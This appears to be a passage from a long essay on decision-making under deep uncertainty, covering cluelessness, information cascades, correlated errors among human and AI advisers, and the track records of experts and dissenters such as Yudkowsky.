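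When the stakes are large, even a slightly better than even chance of doing good can matter a lot. If a project has a 50.1% chance of saving a million lives and a 49.9% chance of causing a million deaths, it saves 2,000 lives in expectation. That is a good reason for Karnofsky to keep working, since he believes the project is more likely to help than harm. But if the officer can't rule out that the chance of success is 49.9%, the project might equally cause 2,000 deaths in expectation. Raising the stakes increases both the possible expected gain and the possible expected loss, so it doesn't help her decide which estimate to use.

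Small advantages can also add up across many projects. Karnofsky told Wiblin that doubling every kind of AI safety work would probably have a better than 51% chance of helping, because the errors of many projects partly cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm. If their results are independent, 101 projects have a 58% chance of doing more good than harm overall, and 10,001 projects have a 98% chance. But if they all depend on the same assumption, they will all help or all do harm, and the chance stays at 51% however many there are.

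### A director who changed his mind

Jesse Clifton gave up his job as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk because of this argument. The center is a research group that tries to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), a joint statement with his successors, he wrote that over about a year he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks. He thought the same might be true of efforts to improve total welfare in general.

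Clifton did not say that the center's work was probably harmful, and he stayed on part-time to help with the transition. He also took a part-time job leading grantmaking on animal welfare at the funder Polaris Ventures. He thought his values were more likely to favor animal welfare work, but that cluelessness might undermine it too. A few months later, DiGiovanni (2025) argued in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* that we could be clueless about even the near-term effects of many projects for animals.

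The center's three conceptual researchers, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that they were probably unaware of many important considerations but still thought the center's work should continue. So colleagues who took the same arguments seriously disagreed about whether they were clueless, and the officer can't settle the question just by deferring to people who have studied it.

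### Whether a guess is better than nothing

DiGiovanni (2026) answers the main objections in *Cluelessness*, a later summary of the debate. Lewis points out that people's guesses about difficult geopolitical questions are better than chance, and thinks similar guesses about which actions help should also be better than nothing. Shulman adds that vaguer probabilities lead to worse predictions and decisions. On this view, if the officer has considered everything and still has a hunch that the campaign would help, she should use it.

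DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that hunches about an action's total effects tend to be right. Such hunches may reflect whatever considerations happened to come to mind, and the officer has no clear way to weigh that risk against the forecasters' success. This is a good reason to give her hunch little weight when it concerns the next billion years. It is less convincing when her hunch is about whether the bill will pass or the regulator will enforce it, because forecasters already answer similar questions.

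Richard Ngo objects that everything we do has some effects we are unaware of, even in simple cases where nobody thinks we are clueless. Nobody can list every consequence of wearing a seat belt, for example, but it would be silly to suspend judgment about whether to wear one. DiGiovanni replies that gaps in our knowledge matter only if they could reasonably change the conclusion. We know how seat belts work and have seen them save many lives, so no reasonable guess about the missing details would make wearing one a bad idea for the wearer. People trying to improve the far future have no such record, and they have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

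MacAskill responds to the simple form of cluelessness by arguing that unpredictable harms and benefits cancel out. DiGiovanni doesn't think the officer can extend this to everything she is unaware of. If the officer discovers a new way for the campaign to backfire, she has learned something about what else she may be missing, and has no reason to think that the remaining unknowns still balance exactly. One reader replied that she should then update in the direction of the evidence, and would no longer be clueless. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't determine an overall update.

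### The replies of 2026

In August 2026 the EA Forum held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 entries. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the winning essays did not significantly change the minds of the judges, who were Clifton, DiGiovanni and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Since DiGiovanni wrote the argument and Clifton had changed jobs because of similar arguments, the judges' reaction is only weak evidence that the replies fail.

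The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the first prize. He argued that even someone who gives a range of probabilities can sometimes show that one choice is better than another. Suppose the officer can fund one of three projects. The first does 100 units of good if AI companies stay in the country and none if they leave. The second does 100 units of good if they leave and none if they stay. The third does 40 units either way. She puts the chance that they stay at anywhere from 35% to 65%.

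Neither of the first two projects beats the third for every possible chance that the companies stay, because each might be worth only 35 units in expectation. But if she tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected value is 50 units whatever that chance is. She therefore has a reason to prefer the coin toss to the third project, so one choice is sometimes better supported than another.

Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Clifton objects that such an action might be terrible on another set. He also dislikes the coin toss, because once the coin lands, the officer will no longer prefer the chosen project to the third one. In the discussion of Thornley (2026), *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley agreed with a reader that his shortcut for ruling out actions doesn't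 work. Thornley's rule also doesn't settle the officer's original choice, since funding the campaign is best at 65% and refusing it is best at 35%.

Magnus Vinding objects that under maximality a single dissenting estimate can overturn a verdict. Maximality ranks a project whose expected value runs from +0.1 to +10 above doing nothing, but not an almost identical project whose range is −0.1 to +10. Vinding would measure how strongly the range favors an action. To compare an action with doing nothing, one of his formulas divides the midpoint of the range by half its width, which gives about 1.02 for the first project and 0.98 for the second. The licensing campaign, which ranges from −3 to +3, scores zero. Clifton thinks that in practice the ends of our ranges are too fuzzy for such scores to be useful. If so, maximality's recommendations must often be unclear too.

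The other second-prize essay, by a writer using the name Impartial Partially, defends a form of bracketing, which means basing a decision only on the effects you can evaluate. In this version, you consider how each affected person would fare and set aside anyone for whom you can't tell. Donors who accept bracketing may have a reason to favor bed nets, whose near-term benefits are well understood. But DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing will settle many choices, because bed nets also seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell which effects are larger.

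### Refusing is also a choice

None of this favors caution. If the officer refuses the grant, the companies stay unlicensed and the money goes to something else, and she doesn't know the total effect of that either. The same is true if she persuades another foundation to refuse. DiGiovanni points out that stopping someone else's project can do great harm on some reasonable estimates, even if it was unclear whether the project would do more good than harm.

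The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that people always have to choose, so they may as well act on their best estimate. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to choose one option over another. They can still have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion. The officer might refuse because the organizers want her to mislead legislators, or because she promised the board to stay out of politics, and neither reason depends on the campaign's effects over the next billion years.

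*How One Clueless Layman Makes Decisions in Animal Welfare* (2026) describes how an animal welfare worker who posts as Jo_ tries to make important decisions while accepting the argument. To avoid choosing at random, Jo_ spent about 30 hours writing a personal decision procedure. The procedure uses low, middle and high estimates of the effects that can be evaluated, and includes indirect effects only when there is fairly strong evidence of their direction.

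Jo_ then repeats the calculation under four combinations of assumptions about which animals can suffer significantly and how much worse extreme pain is than milder pain. When it is possible to support several projects, Jo_ includes one if it looks very good under at least one combination and isn't likely to be very harmful under another. The procedure also rules out projects that involve violence against people or depend on deliberate falsehoods.

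Jo_ considered relying on bracketing instead, but worried about how it would handle new evidence. Suppose seven decent studies find that improving water quality helps farmed shrimp, and an eighth finds that it may do some harm. Bracketing might then require Jo_ to disregard the effect on shrimp, so the extra evidence would leave Jo_ with less to act on. Jo_ admits that the written procedure has a similar problem if applied strictly, and still claims to have no idea whether its recommendations improve the world overall. But other people can criticize the procedure, and Jo_ can revise it.

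Jo_ also worried that copying other people's methods without understanding their flaws could start a cascade of deference, so the procedure requires a note whenever a belief depends on trusting a single source. Jo_ says this is common in the animal movement, where support for stunning shrimp before slaughter seems to go back to one organization's confidence that it was worthwhile.

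## How much independent evidence a consensus contains

Four people at the foundation think the licensing campaign would backfire. They may have four separate reasons, or three of them may have got theirs from the fourth. In the earlier calculation with everyone's figures, this difference moved the officer's credence that the campaign would help from 23% to 65%. Gregory Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky could agree on every principle of deference and still give her opposite advice if they disagreed about how many of the four had looked at the evidence themselves.

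In Lewis's earlier example, Charlie counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's figure already included it. The distortion gets worse as more people join. Suppose each newcomer forms an impression, averages it with every figure announced so far, and announces the result. Adam's impression then makes up half of every later announcement, however many people there are. Beatrice's makes up a sixth of every announcement after hers, and Charlie's makes up a twelfth of every announcement after his.

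The hundredth person's announcement is 50% Adam's impression and 1% their own. If all the impressions have independent errors of the same typical size, this announcement is about as accurate as a plain average of three or four impressions, even though a hundred people examined the evidence. Lewis concedes that modesty can lead to groupthink in this way, where people hold to a consensus they ought to find implausible.

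### When copying is reasonable

People lose even more of one another's evidence when they can see only what others do. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee imagines 100 diners choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows a slight reason to prefer restaurant A, but 99 of the diners also have private evidence that B is better. The one diner with evidence for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's evidence cancels the first's, so she follows the slight reason they all share and goes to A too. Her choice reveals nothing about her own evidence, so the diner after her is in the same position. All 100 diners end up at A, although 99 of them had evidence that B was better.

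Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named and precisely defined information cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change*. In a cascade, once people have seen what those before them did, their best choice is to copy it, whatever their own information suggests.

A version of their model shows how often this goes wrong. Suppose 101 funders decide one after another whether to back a campaign. Each has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

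Ana decides first and follows her own evidence. If she backs the campaign and Ben's evidence also favors it, he backs it too. If his evidence is against it, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both back it and Cara's evidence is against it. Her evidence cancels Ana's, but Ben's decision is still some evidence for the campaign, because he was more likely to back it if his own evidence favored it. So Cara backs it. She would also have backed it if her evidence had been favorable, so later funders learn nothing from her decision. Each is in the same position as Cara and backs the campaign whatever their own evidence.

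The chance that Ana and Ben both decide correctly is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 48%. The chance that both decide wrongly is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 28%. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the process starts again with Cara. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or 37%.

Ana would have been wrong 40% of the time by herself, so the other hundred funders have added almost nothing. On average, fewer than three of them decide before the copying starts. If all 101 had voted on their private evidence instead, the majority would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

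Cara is being sensible when she copies, because she is slightly more likely to be right that way than if she follows her own evidence. The same is true of everyone after her. But her copying hurts later funders, who would have learned something from her choice if she had followed her own evidence. She also has little reason to collect evidence, since she will back the campaign whatever she finds.

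A cascade is fragile if people understand how it started. Cara should put the odds that Ana and Ben are right at about 1.7 to 1, and so should the last funder, because nobody in between has revealed any private evidence. Suppose a newspaper then publishes one piece of evidence against the campaign, no stronger than what each funder had privately. The odds fall to about 1.1 to 1, and the next funder's own evidence matters again. An outsider who mistook 101 agreeing funders for 101 separate assessments would be surprised by how quickly they changed their minds.

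The model assumes that people see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. The officer can ask her colleagues what they know, so a pure cascade is unlikely in a six-person office. It is more likely among people who know only which projects received grants, which organizations their friends joined, and which ideas nobody seems to work on anymore.

### Herding in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with students and two urns. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters secretly picked an urn, and six students each drew a ball in private and put it back. The students then guessed in turn which urn it was, earning money if they were right. They heard the earlier guesses but didn't see anyone else's ball. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds in which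 the draws made one possible, and some led students to the wrong urn.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, later combined the data from 13 experiments of this type and found that people copy less than they should. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above about 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so.

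This stubbornness hurts the people who show it but helps the group. Cara copies at odds of about 1.1 to 1, so a typical participant in her place would have followed her own evidence. If all 101 funders were this stubborn, and knew that the others were too, copying would start only when one side was three decisions ahead. The group would then settle on the wrong answer about 23% of the time instead of 37%. Lewis may be right that people give their own opinions too much weight, but the group could do worse if everyone stopped while still seeing only one another's decisions.

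The funders had only two options, and numerical estimates reveal more of what a person thinks. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) studied such estimates in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, some saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the group's average and some saw every estimate.

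The students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together, but their groups' averages did not become clearly more accurate. The truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so an outsider who assumed it lay in the middle would have been misled more often. The students also grew more confident. The psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that their individual estimates had improved. This fits the cascade model, in which each person gains by listening while the group loses variety.

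Seeing other people's answers can also improve a group's average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked more than a thousand people to estimate quantities and then revise their estimates after seeing those of a few others. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the averages became more accurate, because people whose first estimates were accurate tended to change them less. When one person was at the center of the network, the average moved toward that person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate.

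It seems fairly safe to conclude that all six people at the foundation should write down their estimates before the meeting, and that the director shouldn't speak first. It is less clear whether discussion would then improve the average, as it did in this experiment. People estimating a quantity seem to have some sense of how good their guess is, so the accurate ones hold firm. A colleague with no record of being right or wrong about AI policy may hold firm only because they are the most stubborn.

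### Fifty people worth three

Correlated errors can shrink a group's evidence even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose *n* people's errors each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Averaging *m* independent people would give a variance of σ²/*m*. If we set the two equal, the group is worth

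*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. This is the effective number of judges.

If fifty people's errors correlate at 0.3, their average is as accurate as that of 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 3.2 people with independent errors. A thousand people with the same correlation are equivalent to 3.3 independent people, and the equivalent number can't exceed 1 / 0.3 = 3.33, however large the crowd. If each person is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of fifty is off by about 11 points, and so is the average of a thousand. For the six people at the foundation, a correlation of 0.3 raises the typical error of their average from 8 points to 13.

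By contrast, a newcomer whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises the group's worth from 3.2 to 4.2, if she is as accurate as any one of the fifty and the officer gives her opinion its proper weight. That increase is more than six times what another 950 people like the first fifty would add. This is a good reason to call the legal scholar whom nobody at the foundation has met.

Small differences in the correlation between people's errors greatly change how much independent evidence a group provides. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, based on an earlier study. Fifty people provide as much evidence as about 8.5 independent people if the correlation is 0.1, but only about 3.2 if it is 0.3. Nobody can calculate this correlation for opinions about AI licensing, because measuring people's errors requires knowing the right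 answers.

The officer can still look for signs of correlation. Six independent people who are each right 70% of the time will all agree only 12% of the time. If they agree on one difficult question after another, either the questions are easier than they look or the six people are not independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calls such a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". In one of the paper's calculations, twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. So a few dissenters are no reason to distrust a majority. When nobody dissents, it can be worth checking whether the advisers all relied on the same source.

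The formula measures how much random error averaging removes, so the officer could not use it to learn which way the group is wrong, even with a good estimate of the correlation. The formula also uses the same correlation for every pair of people, but three people at the foundation might trust the same economist while three others have never read him. In that case she would learn more by asking about the economist than by putting an average correlation into the formula.

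### Asking the same machines

People can now also share mistakes because they ask the same AI models for advice. Suppose each of the six people at the foundation is typically off by 20 points, and so is a model they all consult, with errors unrelated to theirs. If each person moves halfway to the model's answer, their individual errors fall to about 14 points. But the error of their average rises from 8 points to 11, because the model's answer now makes up half of that average. If they had written down their own estimates first and then counted the model's answer as a seventh estimate, their average would have been off by less than 8 points.

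They could each ask a different model. If the models' errors were independent too, the error of the group's average would drop to about 6 points. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests those errors are far from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched about 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

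In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

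People aren't fully independent either. Kohli roughly estimated that panels of human annotators answering the same questions were worth four to six independent judges. That is about twice the estimate for the models, though Kohli calculated the human estimate from pooled answers without tracking which person gave which.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. On one test, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time on average. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. The errors of six leading models, including three versions of Google's Gemini, correlated at 0.44. If the six people at the foundation each consulted a different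 one of six models with that correlation, their average would be off by about 8 points, the same as if none of them had consulted a model.

Adding five weaker models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But a majority vote of the three strongest models still scored higher than a vote of all eleven, 93.3% to 91.5%. Independent judgments help only if they come from people or models that know something about the question, so the officer would not improve her decision by polling random strangers.

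A majority vote can also reject a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Unlike the officer's question, these tests have answer keys. Forecasting is closer to her problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest off-the-shelf models made tightly correlated predictions about future events. Spiro tested three older models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the models' errors correlated at 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

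Some of that correlation would appear even between perfect forecasters. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, both are off by 50 points in the same direction, though neither has made a mistake. But all three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, and the human forecasters' combined predictions were much more accurate than any model's.

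Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the human forecasts had moved toward the answers the models would later give. They had, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was true. The study had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. So although there is strong evidence that models share errors, there is little yet on how far people adopt them.

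Shared models could affect which projects get funded. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but if foundations screened proposals this way, an unusual project that one model misunderstood might be rejected everywhere.

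AI can also bring out evidence that a group would otherwise miss. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best candidate for a position using evidence from their own members, each of whom knew things the others didn't. With a language model running the discussion, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without one.

People who ask for more opinions also face more disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied people who consulted three or five AI advisers. Their decisions usually improved, but a nearly even split among five advisers left them uncertain and undermined the benefit. Someone who dislikes that uncertainty may prefer advisers who always agree, but those advisers probably share the most errors.

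### Saying whose opinion it is

In 2022 Sam Clarke suspected that a cascade was forming over AI timelines, which are predictions of when AI will reach some very advanced level. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, he guessed that few of the people who gave a date had worked it out for themselves. If so, they were treating one another's views as independent evidence, even though most of what anyone knew came from perhaps the same ten people. They would hear the same dates repeatedly and conclude that the community had mostly settled the question.

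One of Clarke's readers remembered a case from 2018 in which more than a dozen people said AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of them had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The reader had heard roughly one independent opinion, though it proved correct when AI reached the milestone about a year later. By tracing a consensus to its common source, the officer can work out how many independent opinions it contains, but she still has to judge whether the source is reliable.

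TsviBT, a LessWrong writer who has mentored many newcomers to AI risk research, lists further drawbacks in *Dangers of deference* (2022). People who hold an opinion only because someone else does don't know the details behind it, so they can't tell what to do when circumstances change. They also stop looking for new information, since they plan to defer regardless of what they find. A group full of such people leaves many worthwhile possibilities unexplored.

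People can also be mistaken about the views they copy. A newcomer might see a respected researcher avoid politics and infer that she thinks political campaigns backfire, when she only dislikes meetings. Or an organization might say something for the sake of its public image that its staff don't believe, and its admirers might sincerely adopt it. These problems get worse if people defer to whoever already has the most followers. Lewis complained in 2017 that effective altruists and rationalists readily disagreed with outside experts but deferred far too much to a few "thought leaders" of their own. Some critics say that AI safety still reflects the views of its founders.

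In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), TsviBT accepts that people must defer on most questions and suggests ways to do less damage, the most important of which is to tell others when they are deferring. Like Lewis, TsviBT wants people to report their impressions as well as their adjusted figures. Someone who repeats a claim should say where it came from, so that listeners who hear it again elsewhere don't count it twice and anyone who knows the source is unreliable can discard it.

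At the foundation, one of the objectors might say, "I put the chance that the campaign helps at 35%. Before I talked to anyone, I would have said 50%. I lowered it because of what our economist says about companies leaving, and I haven't checked it." This tells the officer that most of the objection comes from the economist. If another objector gives the same reason, she can count it once and check it with one call to the economist.

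TsviBT also wants people to be able to admit without embarrassment that they are deferring. In many debates, people are expected to abandon a claim they can't defend, which tempts them to pretend they have investigated more than they have. They could instead name the person they trust and invite the challenger to argue with that person. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as visible mistakes in the person's argument or a record of plausible claims that turned out false. Someone who knows no economics can then still respond to evidence about whether the economist they trust is reliable.

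People often find it hard to notice that they are deferring. TsviBT's warning signs include linking an idea with a particular person, being unable to recall the arguments for it, and feeling nervous about saying the opposite. TsviBT has watched newcomers at workshops ask established researchers what matters most, and has never found a good way to make them see that they were copying a consensus.

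These tools work best against cascades. If the 101 funders had published their private evidence along with their decisions, later funders could have added it up, and the chance of ending on the wrong answer would have dropped from 37% to about 2%. The tools do much less about errors with a common cause. Fifty people who honestly report their own impressions still provide only about as much evidence as three independent people if those impressions correlate at 0.3. To do better, some of them must find evidence that the others don't have.

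Impressions may also be less independent than people think. Another of Clarke's readers argued that when someone gives technical reasons for a prediction, we often trust the speaker while believing we are judging the reasons. The people who pass arguments on to us may also have left out the counterarguments. If everyone at the foundation has heard six reasons why licensing would backfire and two why it would help, because that is what their friends talk about, they can all reason carefully and still make the same mistake. Communities can also share errors by rejecting the same people. A third reader worried that when a critic nobody in AI safety takes seriously makes a prediction, the field may become more confident of the opposite.

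Listeners may still fail to use this information. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent. The officer might hear four people name the same economist and still feel outnumbered four to one.

### Researching one view and advising another

Somebody has to produce the independent evidence. If everyone simply adopted the experts' beliefs, nobody would discover anything new for the experts to agree on. Lewis admits that modesty could be parasitic in this way, so he wants some people to keep investigating impressions they believe are probably wrong.

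His model for this is the economist Scott Sumner, who would carry out the consensus policy rather than his own if he became dictator. In *Why Bryan Caplan Almost Always Wins His Bets*, Sumner (2016) compares himself to a fund manager. Share prices are accurate only because many investors search for mispriced shares. But an investor who does this all day should still tell his mother to buy an index fund, which holds a little of everything and doesn't depend on his outsmarting other investors. Similarly, Sumner thinks he should do research without regard to what most economists believe, because that is how he can move the profession toward the truth. But he wouldn't impose his view on a country, since he sees no objective reason to favor it over that of a rival such as Paul Krugman.

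In an earlier post on the economics site Econlib (2016), he explains why he still promotes his views so aggressively. He says this is his job as "a small worker ant" in a vast structure called economics.

The philosopher Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, gives a reason to think this is coherent. He imagines a permanent jury of 99 people who hear the same evidence, never discuss it, and decide by majority. Each juror has a different way of weighing evidence. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. So each juror should think the jury's method is much better than their own. But the jury's method works only because each juror votes using their own, inferior method. If 98 of them copied the other, the jury would be right 60% of the time.

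A juror can therefore vote by her own judgment and then bet on the majority's verdict. Similarly, the officer can tell her colleagues that the campaign looks good to her, spend a month looking for evidence they have missed, and still decide about the grant based on what all six of them know.

Sumner's practice depends on having a consensus worth following. Many economists test one another's models, and their consensus on policy may well contain more independent work than any one of them could do. The officer's four colleagues, however, may all trust the same economist. If she advises by their consensus without checking this, she may be relying on one person's judgment while treating it as the judgment of four.

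The practice can also leave good ideas unused for a long time. Sumner was among the economists who convinced Yudkowsky that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. By Sumner's rule, if Japan had put him in charge of the bank and most economists had disagreed with him, he would have carried out their policy instead of the one he recommended on his blog.

Lewis suspects that many researchers couldn't bear to spend their lives on an idea they believed was probably a dead end, and that the most creative ones may need to be overconfident. He suggests dividing the labor, so that some people pursue unlikely ideas with complete conviction and others, with calmer temperaments, decide how much weight those ideas deserve.

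## Whether experts or dissenters have the better record

Suppose the officer traces all four objections to the same economist. The consensus against her is then much weaker than it looked, but that doesn't make her own view any better. She would still want to know how often people who reject a consensus turn out to be right, and whether they can predict when they will be right.

### Better than chance and usually wrong

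Lewis agrees that some people are unusually good at disagreeing with experts. He compares them to venture capitalists, who back many unlikely companies and profit from the few that succeed. He thinks these dissenters' boldest views do better than chance but are still usually wrong. He also sees little sign that they choose well when to disagree, since they often take radical positions on subjects where nobody has a good explanation of why the experts would be mistaken.

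For example, suppose that when experts agree on the answer to a yes-or-no question, they are right 95% of the time. Someone who rejected their answers at random would be right 5% of the time. A good contrarian might be right 30% of the time, six times as often. Lewis thinks that when she rejects a consensus, other people should become less confident in it, here going from 95% to 70%. Neither they nor she should conclude that she is right, since the consensus is still more likely to be correct, but her 30% is a good reason for her to keep investigating.

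A 30% chance of success can be enough for an investor, who loses at most the money she put in and might make fifty times as much. But the officer's campaign could do harm far beyond its budget. If it has a 30% chance of helping and otherwise does harm, its expected effect is positive only if the possible good is more than about 2.3 times as large as the possible harm.

Even an impressive record may be luck, a worry Lewis credits to MacAskill. Suppose 1,000 people each reject five expert opinions, and each rejection has a 10% chance of being right. About nine of these people will be right at least three times out of five without any special skill, and we will hear only about them.

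Neither Lewis nor the people who argued with him about this had a full tally of successes and failures. One defender of Yudkowsky said that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky admits to an "amazing bet-losing capability", whereas the economist Bryan Caplan, who almost always bets on the consensus, had won every time. Shulman credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes. Lewis credited him with one big win, taking AI seriously early, and little else. A venture capitalist could come out ahead with one win of that size, even after many losses.

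### Six of Yudkowsky's mistakes

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, examined Yudkowsky's record in more detail. Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that AI with the wrong goals was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on this question more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

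His two clearest examples are old. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he and his small team expected to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a few programmers in a basement find some deep insights and write an AI that can improve its own code. The AI would need little computing power and abruptly transform the world. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was far too confident in this scenario, because recent progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. He adds that Hanson also erred in that debate by praising Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

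Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky saw the early arguments that AI would be catastrophic as much stronger than they were. He thinks Yudkowsky made the same mistake with arguments that used theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. Garfinkel's sixth complaint is that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Yudkowsky's prediction from 1999 is relevant because, as Garfinkel points out, it closely resembles his prediction from 2022. In both cases, he was much more confident than other people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. He had thought hard about nanotechnology and helped found an institute partly because of his conclusions.

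Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked the examples. He thinks this is fair because Yudkowsky's admirers already know about his successes, which Yudkowsky often mentions himself. But six mistakes could come from ten big predictions or a hundred, so the list doesn't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. At most, it shows that he can be both very confident and very wrong, and that anyone who thought otherwise should revise that view.

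One reader said he could write a more damning list about any other leading effective altruist. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and that the 2001 forecast was presented as "only a guess". Yudkowsky also still believed the arguments from the later examples, so he could hardly admit they were wrong. Another reader answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from your record, though visibly learning from it should count in your favor.

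Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he chose the cases, which were the first ones that came to mind after he had read a lot of old documents. He also said he might drop the example about rational choice. He still thought the record suggested a strong bias toward dramatic predictions.

Ngo objected instead that people who break new ground will always have made some bad predictions. He thinks cautious researchers look better mainly because they have made no big claims to check. Scoring people on their track records also favors those who report all-things-considered beliefs, which take other people's views into account, over those who report their own impressions. If everyone then defers to the people with the best scores, they will mostly be deferring to people who were deferring to someone else. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give him a lot of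 influence over which ideas to take seriously.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but didn't think this made Yudkowsky's probabilities more reliable. Part of the disagreement is about how much the exact probabilities matter. Ngo thought that halving one of Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change a decision about an AI grant. A reader who knew grantmaking well replied that it often would, because people in this field push in opposite directions with high stakes on both sides.

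The reader has the better argument about whether an action helps or harms. In the earlier licensing example, the law helps only if the initial risk of losing control of AI is above 10%, so it helps at 15%. But if the 15% came from someone whose estimates are twice as high as they should be, the real risk is 7.5%, and the law harms. Ngo answers that altruists should usually avoid projects whose expected good and harm are this close. The officer could use that advice if she had a project to fund instead that more clearly helps, but she would also need to know roughly how large the good and the harm are.

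### Experts against superforecasters

Comparisons are fairer when everyone answers the same questions and nobody chooses the examples afterward. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, compared 169 participants this way. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The organizers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who predict the near future well have distinctive views about the distant future.

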